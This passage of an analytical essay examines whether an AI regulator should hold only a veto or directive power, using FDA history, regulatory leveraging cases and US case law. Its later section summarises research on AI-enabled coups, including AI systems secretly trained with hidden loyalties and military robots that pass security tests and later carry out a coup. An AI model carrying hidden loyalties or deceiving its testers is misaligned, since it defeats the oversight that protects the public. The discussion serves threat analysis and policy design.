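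Kelsey therefore stopped the drug under the weaker rule. But this depended on one official answering on time, and a busier reviewer might have missed a deadline and let thalidomide through. The rule also covered only sales, so while the application was pending, the company gave the drug to more than a thousand American doctors to try on their patients.

In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris amendments, which required the FDA's explicit approval before any new drug could be sold. The FDA still had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, but if it missed that deadline the drug stayed off the market. Companies also had to show that a drug worked, and the FDA gained authority over clinical research.

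The scandal was only part of the reason for the amendments. In Carpenter's account, which Asterisk summarises, the FDA had helped to draft a reform bill that was failing in Congress. Senator Estes Kefauver's subcommittee then leaked Kelsey's story to Morton Mintz of *The Washington Post*, who published it in July 1962, and President Kennedy gave her a medal in August. Thalidomide was an odd argument for making companies prove effectiveness, since the drug's problem was that it injured children, not that it failed as a sedative. Still, the story led Congress to give the FDA more power just after the agency had used its existing power well.

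The new default also changed who suffers from delay. Before 1962, a slow reviewer risked releasing a dangerous drug, but afterwards delay kept every drug off the market, good or bad, and the harm fell on the company and its potential patients.

### Power without refusals

Phase I drug trials check basic toxicity in people who do not have the disease, and Phases II and III examine safety and efficacy in patients who do. Carpenter points out that companies sometimes abandon a promising and potentially profitable compound in Phase II because they expect that it will not meet the FDA's criteria. The agency's veto power determines the outcome in these cases even though the agency has made no decision, and the press rarely reports them.

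In an invented example, finishing the trials of a compound would cost $200 million and approval would bring in $500 million, so the company should continue only if the chance of approval is above 40 per cent. It puts the chance at 50 per cent until an FDA official says in a speech that the agency has become sceptical of this type of trial. The company then lowers its estimate to 35 per cent and ends the project, although the FDA has refused nothing. If the company misread the speech, nobody will ever know that patients lost a drug the agency would have approved.

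Counting refusals therefore understates a gatekeeper's power. An AI authority that had approved every model it saw might have deterred many others, or none. It would be hard to find out which, because companies also drop products that do not work or will not sell, and they may prefer to blame the regulator. Ganghof's warning about identifying veto players after the fact applies here.

Clear standards help companies guess more accurately what the FDA will accept. In 1982 the young biotechnology company Genentech did not ask the FDA whether it would accept the results the company planned to measure in a trial, and the rejection surprised it. The Asterisk reviewer writes that the agency now meets companies routinely and publishes detailed explanations of the evidence it expects. As a result, companies waste less money, and the agency can steer their research more closely without giving an order.

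### Testing joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this kind of regime approval regulation. Under their definition, the regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets all the conditions such a regime needs.

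Testing and veto power can exist separately. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required AI developers to report certain test results to the government but did not require approval before release. By contrast, a city that limits the number of taxis can veto new ones without learning how well anyone drives.

The regulator's veto and the tests it requires strengthen each other. The veto gives companies a reason to run the tests properly, since the regulator may reject a product after a poor trial, and it lets the regulator set testing rules that companies will follow. The tests give the regulator the information it needs to use the veto sensibly. Carpenter and Ezell add that testing methods often come from outside the agency. The FDA's view of phased trials, for example, owed much to cancer researchers at the National Cancer Institute.

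Patents make new drugs more profitable than old ones, so a drug company's future depends on a series of approvals from the same agency. Even a very profitable company therefore has reason to stay on good terms with the agency, because a good reputation can raise the chance of approval and shorten the wait.

In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting use a mathematical model to examine how firms respond to a regulator that is stricter than they are. A product has an unknown quality *x* between 0 and 1. The firm receives *x* if the regulator approves the product and nothing otherwise. The regulator receives *x* − *k* if it approves the product, so it wants to approve only products whose expected quality is above *k*. The firm starts with a better estimate of *x* than the regulator has. It can apply for approval immediately, withdraw, or pay for an experiment whose result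 both see. After two experiments, it must apply or withdraw.

A numerical example of the model shows why the firm tests. Suppose that a strong product has an expected quality of 2/10, a weak one has 1/10, and the regulator's bar, *k*, is 0.22. Each successful experiment adds one to the top and bottom of the fraction, while each failure adds one only to the bottom. After one success, the strong product reaches 3/11, or about 0.27, which is above the bar. The weak product reaches only 2/11, or about 0.18, and needs a second success to rise above the bar, at 3/12, or 0.25.

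Without a regulator, neither firm would pay for an experiment, because either product would be worth selling even after two failures. With the bar at 0.22, both have to test or give up. The model leaves out lawsuits and lost customers, which give real companies some reason to test anyway. It also implies that a regulator with a lower standard than the firm's own doesn't need to impose hurdles.

In Carpenter and Ting's equilibrium, the firms with the best information and early results tend to apply first, and the others withdraw or keep experimenting. The regulator can deter the worst products but cannot screen out those just below its standard. As a result, the products it approves are often worth exactly *k* on average, so it is no better off than if it had refused them, like the regulator that accepted a release at 8. Testing improves the products that reach the regulator, but the applicant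 still takes most of the gain.

The model also predicts that the bad products a regulator approves will come disproportionately from large firms, for which experiments are cheap, when development is short, and from smaller firms when it is long. Carpenter and Ting found support for this in about 25 years of FDA decisions on new drugs, but their data were observational, so they could not rule out other explanations.

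### What the gate cannot do

The FDA can refuse a poor drug, but it cannot order a company to invent a good one or to market a drug the agency has approved. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) observes that market incentives often discourage companies from investing in affordable drugs for groups that shareholders do not value highly. The FDA cannot correct this by refusing applications, because companies do not apply to sell drugs that have not been developed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA quickly published the standard vaccines would have to meet, and its reviewers worked around the clock, but other parts of the government paid for much of the vaccines' development.

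A gatekeeper's power also depends on the size of the market it guards. Carpenter expected in 2010 that the FDA's veto would matter less as other countries' markets grew and companies could make a profit without selling in the United States. A country that vetoed AI models would have the same problem if developers could earn enough elsewhere.

The FDA has less power over a company after it approves the company's drug. *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies* (Mezher, 2017) explains that until 2007 the agency could only ask companies to agree in writing to further studies. MM+M (2008) reported that companies had never started 911, or 71 per cent, of the studies they still owed. A law passed in 2007 allowed the FDA to require studies and to fine companies that neglected them.

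Moore and Furberg (2014), in *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, examined the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, just after this change. According to Healio's *Expedited FDA reviews examined in new study* (2013), the agency required 85 post-marketing studies for 19 of the 20 drugs. By 2013 companies had fulfilled 26 of these requirements and submitted eight more studies for review, leaving 51 studies outstanding. For the eight drugs that received expedited review, companies had tested efficacy in a median of 104 patients, compared with 508 for the others. Expedited review thus moved some of the burden of proof to after approval, when the agency has the least leverage.

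More recent figures are mixed. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* for fiscal year 2024 lists 1,636 open requirements, of which 489 were off schedule. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*, wrote that most manufacturers had met their requirements, but this is too generous because the on-schedule group includes 616 studies that companies had not started and did not yet have to start. Older requirements are more informative. Of the 316 that the FDA set in fiscal 2018, companies had fulfilled 112 by September 2024 and were late with 75, and the agency had released them from another 64.

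US law bars the FDA from fining companies for neglecting required studies in children. McGonigle and Bourgeois (2025), in *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act*, followed 137 such studies and found delays in 65. The FDA sent noncompliance letters about nine of them. Companies then completed two of the nine, and the other seven were still late a median of four years after the letter.

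By contrast, Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study*, reports that Maximilian Siebert and colleagues found that companies had completed 76 of 88 post-marketing trials for drugs approved between 2016 and 2023. The FDA set almost 300 requirements a year for much of that period, so these trials are a small part of the total and may not be typical.

The default explains much of the difference between the two stages. A company that neglects a test before approval cannot sell the drug, but one that neglects a study afterwards can keep selling it. The FDA can withdraw the drug, but this would also hurt the patients who rely on it. Some delays have causes other than evasion. The agency mentions that it is hard to enroll patients in a trial of a drug that is already on the market, presumably because they can get it without joining.

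### Drug lag and the value of testing

Critics of the 1962 amendments complained of a "drug lag", meaning that new medicines reached Europeans before Americans. Their standard example is beta-blockers, which reduce the workload of the heart. William Wardell estimated that the late introduction of one of them, alprenolol, caused more than 10,000 deaths a year in the United States. Carpenter and Ting call the claim plausible but note that it lacked a rigorous statistical method and that they knew of no replication. A later account by Hilts estimates fewer deaths and blames the FDA less, but they consider that account thin as well.

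David Graham, an FDA epidemiologist, made a comparable estimate for the opposite mistake. In 2004 Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. Graham suggested in a controversial memorandum that the drug had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths from 1999 to 2003, or roughly 5,000 to 11,000 a year. Neither estimate is reliable enough to establish which mistake has caused more deaths.

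Miller argues that approving a harmful drug brings officials attacks from the media and Congress and can end their careers, while hardly anyone notices when a good drug never arrives. Officials therefore refuse or delay too much, like the regulator in the earlier example who rejected small improvements for fear of blame. This argument seems right when the people a drug would help do not know who they are. In the 1980s, however, cancer and AIDS patients knew what they were missing. They demanded access to experimental drugs, and the FDA introduced faster ways to approve them.

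The Asterisk reviewer, a former FDA employee, believes the drug lag has gone and the FDA has recently been the fastest reviewer of drugs in the world. Companies have paid fees to fund reviews since 1992, and the agency's staff more than doubled between 2008 and 2019. Even if the reviewer is right, being faster than other countries' regulators answers only part of the criticism. Regulators elsewhere have adopted the FDA's model, so comparing the agency with them cannot show how long patients everywhere wait for trials to finish. Carpenter and Ezell say the main cost of this type of regulation comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision.

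A gatekeeper may be able to hand the evaluation to others and keep the veto. Miller describes a pilot from 1992 to 1994 in which the FDA paid the Mitre Corporation, a non-profit consultancy, to review five applications to supplement existing drug approvals. Mitre took two to four months over each, and its recommendations agreed with the FDA's in all five, though that is a tiny sample.

Carpenter defends the gate by arguing that testing makes the market more trustworthy as well as safer. Patients and doctors can rarely judge a drug themselves, so if useless and harmful drugs were sold beside good ones, they would have reason to distrust every drug. Required tests help them tell which drugs are good. The AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's related point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The same may be true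 of AI models, whose abilities often surprise their own developers.

Carpenter presents the claim about trust as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect. The share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring drugs were safe and effective fell from 61 per cent in 2000 to 36 per cent in 2006, after the Vioxx scandal. But trust in the agency fell even more sharply after it authorised COVID-19 vaccines that the Asterisk reviewer considers a triumph, so good testing does not guarantee trust. The amount of testing can also change while the veto stays the same. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of studies supporting each approval has declined steadily since 2016.

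### Refusal for political reasons

A gatekeeper can also refuse a product that its own experts want to approve. Under President George W. Bush, FDA Commissioner Lester Crawford overruled a decision to allow nonprescription sales of Plan B, an emergency contraceptive taken after sex. Carpenter condemns this as contrary to both the data and the consensus in the agency. Miller accepts the criticism, though he disagrees with Carpenter about much else.

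The agency later allowed adults to buy the pill without a prescription, and in December 2011 it was ready to remove the remaining age limit. Kathleen Sebelius, President Obama's Secretary of Health and Human Services, ordered it to refuse. In April 2013 a federal judge, Edward Korman, overturned the refusal, finding that it was political and had no scientific justification. That June, the FDA approved sale without an age limit.

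Miller accuses an earlier commissioner, David Kessler, of similar conduct, writing that he had officials search for reasons not to approve a hormone for cattle because Vice President Al Gore thought it politically incorrect. This is one hostile witness's account, whereas a court reviewed the Plan B refusal. The judge could compare Sebelius's decision with the FDA's scientific review, which had favoured approval. If the agency had held a veto with no duty to examine test results, the judge would have had much less evidence that the refusal was political.

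## How the power to refuse becomes the power to command

Sebelius wanted the refusal itself. An official with the same power could instead approve on conditions, and simple arithmetic shows how much the official can obtain this way.

### How much a veto can buy

Let *V* be what approval is worth to a developer, and *W* what the developer can get from its best alternative without approval. The developer will accept conditions that cost it up to *V* − *W*, because beyond that point it does better without approval. Suppose that approval of a model is worth $10 billion, and that selling only abroad, which the authority cannot stop, is worth $6 billion. The authority can then impose conditions that cost the developer up to $4 billion. If it could stop the foreign sales too, the developer would get nothing without approval, and the limit would rise to $10 billion.

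The bound measures only what a condition costs the company. Letting an official choose one director, or see each new model a month early, might cost the company a few million dollars but be worth far more to the official. The official can therefore gain a lot of power even when the gap between *V* and *W* is small.

An authority can also impose conditions if it only has the power to delay. Suppose it must eventually approve the model but can take sixty days to do so, and each day costs the company $50 million. The full delay would cost $3 billion, so the company would accept conditions costing up to that much in return for immediate approval. If a final refusal would cost the company $4 billion, the power to delay gives the authority three-quarters as much leverage as the power to refuse.

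The timing of a veto also affects how much the developer stands to lose. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and earns $10 billion if the authority approves it, but nothing otherwise. Before training, a refusal costs the developer $7 billion, because the developer can still save the $3 billion. After training, a refusal costs the whole $10 billion. A veto over release lets more training go ahead than a veto over the run does, as the example of gatekeeping suggested, but it also exposes the developer to a larger loss.

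This works only if the authority has discretion, since an official who cannot lawfully refuse approval has nothing to offer in return for concessions. The developer also has to believe the threat. A minister who has promised hospitals the model by spring will struggle to convince anyone that she might block it. Finally, there must be no quick appeal. If a court would certainly order approval within four days, the company could reject the conditions and lose only $200 million. The table compares these cases for the company whose approval is worth $10 billion.

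| What happens if the developer rejects the conditions | What the developer is left with | Room for conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Final refusal, but foreign sales continue | $6 billion | $4 billion |
| Final refusal, and no foreign sales | Nothing | $10 billion |
| Approval after sixty days | $7 billion | $3 billion |
| Court orders approval within four days | $9.8 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Immediate approval, because the model passed a fixed test and the law then requires it | $10 billion | None |

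In the last row, the developer gets *V* whether or not it agrees to anything else, so *W* equals *V* and the leverage is gone. This protects only a developer that complies. If a developer's model fails the test, an official could still offer to overlook the failure in return for something else. The test also has to be definite, because a duty to approve every model of "acceptable risk" gives the discretion back to whoever decides what is acceptable. The duty needs a deadline too, or an official could block a model by delaying the decision.

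### Regulatory leveraging

The law professors William Kovacic and David Hyman call this practice "regulatory leveraging" and ask in *Regulatory Leveraging* (2016) whether it is a problem or a solution. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, also titled *Regulatory Leveraging* (2016), describes a regulator that uses its gatekeeping authority to win concessions it might not otherwise have obtained. Most of their examples come from mergers, which in many industries need an agency's approval. Companies want that approval quickly and rarely go to court over it, so the agency can bargain for concessions.

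Some conditions address the harm that would justify a refusal. When the engineering company Bosch wanted to buy a rival in 2012, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) feared a near-monopoly in equipment for servicing car air conditioning. It approved the purchase after Bosch agreed to sell its own business in that field. On the same day, the FTC announced that Bosch had given up the rival's claims in an older patent dispute. Kovacic and Hyman suspect a package deal, though they concede that the announcement does not prove there was one.

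Other conditions have little to do with the harm. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must decide whether a merger serves "the public interest", a phrase that can cover almost anything. In 2016 it made Charter Communications accept net neutrality rules, which require internet providers to treat all traffic alike, as a condition of a merger. According to Kovacic and Hyman, the FCC had been unable to impose these rules by direct regulation. The same year, the District of Columbia's utility regulator approved an energy merger on terms that included moving offices to the city, hiring unionised workers and giving at least $1.9 million a year to local charities.

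In 2013, the lender Ally Financial needed two banking regulators to approve a change in its legal status. A third agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, was investigating whether car dealers charged minority borrowers more for loans that Ally financed. Ally's former chief executive says the bureau threatened to derail the approvals unless Ally settled, which it did for $100 million. He is not a neutral witness, but internal memos confirm that the bureau's staff knew Ally faced a deadline and how this affected its bargaining position. The bureau had no authority over car dealers and did not control the approvals, but being able to delay the approvals was enough to put pressure on Ally.

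A regulator can make informal threats even when no application is pending. In a later version of their argument, written for the Cato Institute, Kovacic and Hyman recall that in 1971 the FCC released a list of songs that it believed promoted illicit drugs, including "Lucy in the Sky with Diamonds". Some radio stations, which depended on the FCC for their licences, responded by dropping "Puff the Magic Dragon". A vague threat can lead companies to give up more than the regulator asked for, because they have to guess what it will allow and will leave a margin for error.

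When approval is refused selectively, a developer loses more by rejecting the conditions attached to it. In the example above, foreign sales were worth $6 billion to a developer without approval. Suppose its rivals get approval and use their profits at home to undercut it abroad, reducing the value of those sales to $4 billion. The room for conditions then grows from $4 billion to $6 billion. Merger conditions are selective because they bind only companies that need a merger approved, and Charter ended up with obligations that its bigger rivals did not have.

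Kovacic and Hyman test their readers' sympathies with a list of invented demands. In one, Google gets a merger approved only if it builds a back door into Gmail for the National Security Agency. This resembles the mail-reading system in the first section, and Google would build it if the merger was worth more than the back door cost. Kovacic and Hyman do not claim that any agency has gone that far, and they admit that nobody knows how often leveraging happens or how well it works. The FTC has sometimes declined to use leveraging. When Google bought the advertising company DoubleClick, some FTC staff wanted to use the review to extract privacy commitments, but the agency decided that its merger powers were only for protecting competition.

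### Nvidia, AMD and the Chinese market

Three American cases since 2025 have extended leveraging well beyond mergers. The first concerns the chips that train and run AI models. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China. Nvidia (2025) took a charge of $4.5 billion for surplus stock and purchase commitments, in a quarter when its H20 sales were $4.6 billion. The government's reason was security, and Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) quotes Nvidia's explanation that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The restriction also covered the MI308, made by Nvidia's competitor AMD.

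According to newspaper reports that DW summarised, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump in August and agreed to give the government a share of the revenue. The Commerce Department began issuing H20 licences the same week. Trump confirmed that both companies would pay 15 per cent of their Chinese sales. He said he had first wanted 20 per cent but Huang had negotiated him down (Fortune, 2025).

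Trump defended the deal by calling the H20 obsolete, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented it as a model for other companies. Neither defence shows how the payment reduces the danger. Nvidia's payment does not make the chip less useful to China if it would help build a dangerous supercomputer. If the chip is obsolete, the government had no security reason to withhold the licence and therefore no grounds to charge for it.

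The demand also had an odd legal form. Nvidia's finance chief said the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15 per cent but had published no regulation requiring it (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia warned investors in a filing that such a request might lead to litigation, and added that it had not yet shipped any H20s under the licences (quoted in Capital Brief). It later reported about $60 million of such sales, 15 per cent of which is only $9 million.

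The government then found a more regular way to collect. In December 2025 it said that Nvidia could sell China a better chip, the H200, in return for 25 per cent of the sales. A month later, Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips imported for use outside the United States, as White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains. Williams, Acton and colleagues (2026) reported in *US government to take 25% cut of AMD, NVIDIA AI sales* that the tariff was the means of carrying out the deal. The licence requires the chips to pass through the United States for inspection before they go to China, which makes them imports. The official rationale, according to the National Law Review, is to charge for imports that do not help build up the American technology industry. A published tariff is easier to see and challenge than an expectation,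 but it does no more to keep the chips out of a Chinese supercomputer.

China's government also had a veto. By May 2026 the United States had cleared H200 sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not approved the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026). In August, Nvidia was still assuming no revenue from Chinese data centres in its next quarter. If a second government blocks a sale, the first government's approval has no effect, and a percentage of the proceeds brings in no money.

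### The golden share in US Steel

The Japanese company Nippon Steel agreed in December 2023 to buy US Steel for nearly $15 billion. American law lets the president suspend or prohibit a foreign purchase that threatens national security, and President Biden prohibited this one on 3 January 2025. The companies sued, claiming that his reasons were political. President Trump had also vowed to block the purchase, but he ordered a new review. His order of 13 June, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel*, kept the prohibition unless the companies signed an agreement materially consistent with the government's draft.

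The companies signed a national security agreement with the government. Hunton's *Nippon Steel Completes Acquisition of US Steel Under National Security Agreement* lists the published terms, which include about $11 billion of investment by 2028, an American chief executive and a board with an American majority. The government also received a "golden share", which carries no financial stake but lets it appoint a director. US Steel needs the president's consent to cut the promised investment, move its headquarters, change its name or close certain plants. Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025) reports that this power of consent belongs to Donald J. Trump by name, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments under other presidents. The full agreement remained unpublished. The Associated Press also reported that the risk of a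 permanent block had pushed Nippon Steel to improve its offer.

The government started with a veto over one purchase and ended up with a permanent say over how a company runs. The agreement describes the government's power over plant closures as a right of consent, but it is a directive power, like the order to keep a model running, because if the government refused to let a plant close, US Steel would have to keep paying workers and buying materials.

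In September 2025 US Steel announced that it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City, Illinois, then reversed the decision. Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision to Stop Processing* (2025) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told the company Trump would use the golden share. The White House said in a statement, reported in Transport Topics, that it acted "with the threat" of the share. US Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, later denied that Trump had vetoed the decision, in CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*. Both accounts could be true, since a company that gives in to the threat of a veto never receives a formal one. Burritt also said that customer demand had since led the company to restart a blast furnace at Granite City, so the reversal may have cost it little.

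By June 2026, Lutnick was describing the government's approach as "noses in, fingers out" in CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*. He indicated that the government had not needed to use the share, but that the company had to take it into account whenever it considered a cost-saving change. Drug companies anticipate the FDA's decisions in much the same way, although the FDA publishes its standards.

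The official defence is again security. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025), the president wrote that American security depends on the company's continued operation and its plants. This defence is stronger than the one for the chip deal, because a promise to keep making steel at home addresses the fear that a foreign owner would stop. It is less clear how the company's name affects security.

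### Faster reviews for favoured drugs

The FDA's national priority vouchers offer companies faster drug reviews. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* gives a target of one to two months, compared with more than six months under its other priority programmes. BioSpace's *FDA Opens Pilot Run of Commissioner Voucher Program* puts the usual review at ten to twelve months. For a hypothetical drug that would earn $2 million a day, a review eight months shorter is worth about $480 million, and by the earlier reasoning the company would accept commitments costing up to that amount in return.

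The FDA awards vouchers for five priorities. Three are medical, such as responding to a public health crisis, and the other two are making drugs more affordable and moving their development or manufacture to the United States. Brookings' *FDA's new Commissioner's National Priority Voucher has lofty goals. Can it deliver?* explains that companies earn a voucher by proposing plans to advance these priorities. The FDA has no authority to set drug prices or tell a company where to build a factory, but the vouchers let it influence both without refusing or slowing anyone's application. Reviewers' time is limited, however, and if vouchers drew staff away from other drugs, companies without vouchers would be mildly penalized.

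The agency maintains that its scientific standard has not changed. Its review teams still make independent recommendations, and the usual FDA centre still makes the decision. In the FDA's announcement of the programme, Commissioner Marty Makary compared the new procedure to meetings where a team of doctors decides how to treat a cancer patient. By August 2026 the agency had announced ten approvals under the programme, including a gene therapy for hearing loss.

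Whatever the standard for approval, somebody has to choose who gets the vouchers. According to the American Action Forum, the review divisions nominate candidates and a senior committee selects among them. David Ridley, an economist who helped design an older voucher scheme, welcomed the experiment but told BioCentury that it "requires the government to pick winners". Some drug company chiefs worried about the broad criteria and the commissioner's central role. Offering a voucher is different from making a threat as long as the ordinary review stays as quick as before, but a company racing a rival that has a voucher may feel little difference.

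### The case for conditions

A defender of conditional approval can fairly reply that it also lets a gatekeeper get products made safer. A regulator that could only approve or reject a flawed model would have to accept the flaw or deny everyone the model's benefits. If a better filter would stop the model from helping with biological weapons, requiring the filter as a condition of approval is better than either. Drug trials are conditions of this kind. Kovacic and Hyman also accept that leveraging can settle several disputes at once and that Congress sometimes intends an agency to have this flexibility.

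These points are all right, and they are a good reason to keep conditions, but only those that reduce the harm for which the authority could have refused. They justify the filter but not a percentage of sales.

Unrelated conditions can also crowd out useful ones, because every condition draws on the same *V* − *W*. In the example with $4 billion of room, safeguards costing $3 billion leave $1 billion for anything else. An official who also wants the company to put $2 billion into a factory in his home state has to give up $1 billion of safeguards or lose the deal. So even a public that liked the factory should worry about the safeguards it displaced.

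The line is hard to draw in practice. Nearly anything can count as security if the official describes it broadly enough, as the clause about US Steel's name suggests. American courts have had to draw a similar line for building permits.

### Legal limits in the United States

In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace their beach bungalow with a larger house. The commission would permit this only if they let the public walk across their part of the beach. It argued that the house would block the view of the sea from the road. But a path along the beach would not help people on the road see the water. The Supreme Court held that a condition must have an "essential nexus", or link, to the harm that would justify refusing the permit. Without that link, the Court said, the demand was "an out-and-out plan of extortion".

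*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a limit on how much officials can demand in return for a permit. A shop owner wanted to expand, and the city asked for about a tenth of her land for flood drainage and a path for pedestrians and cyclists. The Court accepted that a bigger shop could worsen flooding and traffic, but held that the city had to show its demands were in "rough proportionality" to these effects and had not done so. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Court applied both tests to demands for money, and to permits that officials refuse because the applicant rejected their terms.

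The filter would easily pass these tests and the 15 per cent share would fail the first. However, the cases concern land and the Constitution's rule against taking property without compensation. Courts have given the government more freedom to set conditions on the sale of dangerous products. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court let the government disclose a pesticide maker's data as a condition of registering its product, provided the company knew the terms and they were rationally related to a legitimate government interest. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) ruled for raisin growers who had to hand over part of their crop to be allowed to sell the rest. The Court did not regard selling raisins as a special benefit that the government could grant on such a condition. A model that can help design a pathogen looks more like the pesticide, so an applicant for an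 AI licence might well get only the weaker protection of *Monsanto*.

Other laws limit particular bargains. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for considering a licence application. Nvidia could cite both against the original 15 per cent, and they may explain why the government turned to a tariff on imports. But these limits are hard to enforce in court. The 2018 act exempts export licensing from the usual judicial review of agency decisions, and the law on foreign purchases bars courts from reviewing the president's decision to prohibit one. Above all, a company that has accepted a deal has little reason to sue an official whose approval it will need again.

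*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) reached the Supreme Court because the NRA, the target of the pressure, sued after an insurer gave in to it. Maria Vullo headed New York's financial regulator. According to the NRA, she told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun advocacy groups. The Court had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, and it held unanimously that, if true, Vullo's conduct violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not use their power over a regulated company to coerce it into punishing speech they dislike.

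This rule would apply to an official who pressed a cloud provider to drop an AI developer for criticising the government. If the official was instead punishing the developer for refusing to build something, the developer would first have to persuade a court that its refusal was a form of speech. Winning on the principle may not bring compensation. When the NRA's case went back to the appeals court, the judges ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. Officials who try the same thing now will find that defence harder to use.

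## Which power is easier to abuse

A share of chip sales or a say over steel plants would be a small prize for someone who wanted to use AI to take over a government. The argument that directive power is the greater danger starts from what such a person would need:

1. A group that wants to seize or entrench power with AI needs systems that serve it.
2. A pure veto cannot produce such systems.
3. Authority to direct purposes can.

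If these premises are true, a faction that captured an agency with only a veto could do a lot of damage but could not use the agency to take power. The argument does not cover orders about precautions, which also carry some risk. For example, an official with the authority to demand a model's weights for inspection could pass them to allies in the army.

### How a small group could use AI to take power

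Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought examined what such a group might do in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Coups have always needed many people, including soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep the ministries running, so a plot can fail if enough of them refuse. In veto-player terms, these people hold an informal veto over anyone who wants to rule by force.

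Advanced AI could remove that veto. Military or political leaders could replace staff with systems that obey only them. The people who run an AI project could also give its systems hidden loyalties by secretly training them to serve a particular person or group. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in areas such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

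Authority to direct purposes would help with all of these. A minister who held it could order a company to build the replacement systems and supply them to one office. The order would also look lawful, so an engineer who would never help a conspirator might well carry it out. Nobody has yet staged a coup of this kind, so the argument depends on predictions about what future systems will be able to do.

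However, some of these routes do not need a government order. The head of an AI company could build a system with hidden loyalties, and an accomplice at the regulator would only have to approve it, perhaps after ignoring an auditor's warning. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, but a captured regulator could defeat this safeguard by refusing every supplier except one.

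### A year with a captured agency

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, make all the frontier models in a country. A faction in the government expects to lose an election in twelve months and has just put its own people in charge of the AI agency. The faction wants a system that reads citizens' messages and identifies protest organisers. Each company plans a major release during the year. The courts and newspapers still work, so the agency cannot openly exceed its legal powers.

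If the agency has only directive power, it orders Alder in the first month to adapt its best existing model so that it can read messages, and to supply the result only to the interior ministry. Alder's engineers may resign or talk to a newspaper, and the company may sue. But the agency can give the same order to Birch and Cedar, and it needs only one of the three to comply. Adapting a finished model takes much less work than training a new one, so the ministry could plausibly be using the system well before the election.

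Opposition newspapers want to use Birch's next release to search government records. This agency has no power to forbid the release, but it can get much the same effect by ordering Birch to assign all its chips and staff to government work.

Now suppose the agency can only block releases, but can decide separately for each company. In the spring it approves Alder's release and refuses Birch's and Cedar's, citing safety. By summer, Birch and Cedar are losing customers and staff to Alder. They can sue, and a court might overturn the refusals as one did with Plan B, but the case may well continue into the next year. In the autumn, Alder needs approval for another model. Its managers have seen what happened to their rivals, and they might offer the ministry a message-reading system before anyone asks for one.

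If Alder's managers would rather not build the system, the faction cannot make them. The faction then faces a weaker opposition in the election but lacks the system it wanted. Birch's older product also stays on sale, because this agency can stop only new releases.

An agency that has to block everyone or nobody is less useful to the faction. If it blocks everyone, the opposition newspapers do not get Birch's new model, but the ministry gets nothing new either. The freeze would still help the faction if the army already had a powerful model under an earlier contract, since nobody at home could catch up during the year. But three large companies and all their customers would be angry at the government just before an election, and foreign developers would continue their work.

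The faction could also threaten a freeze to get favours. Suppose each company earns $10 billion from its release if the agency approves all three, $24 billion if it is the only one approved, and nothing if the agency refuses it. An agency that can choose a single winner could get favours that cost the winner up to $24 billion. An agency that must treat all three alike could get at most $10 billion from a single company, and each company would rather wait for a rival to pay, because all three would benefit. If the companies bargained together, they could offer up to $30 billion, so equal treatment does not remove the agency's leverage. But it makes a secret deal harder, because three competitors would have to keep the secret and none would gain an advantage over the others.

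### China's gate for public AI services

The faction in this example faced an election. A government that already controls the police and faces no real election may not need new AI systems to stay in power. It may only need to keep useful systems away from its opponents and stop everyone's chatbots from discussing certain subjects. A veto suits both purposes, as China's rules for public AI services illustrate.

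The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. In AGORA's English text, Article 4 requires services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. It also prohibits content that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, and requires providers to take measures against discrimination. The same article therefore serves some purposes that most governments share and others that protect the ruling party.

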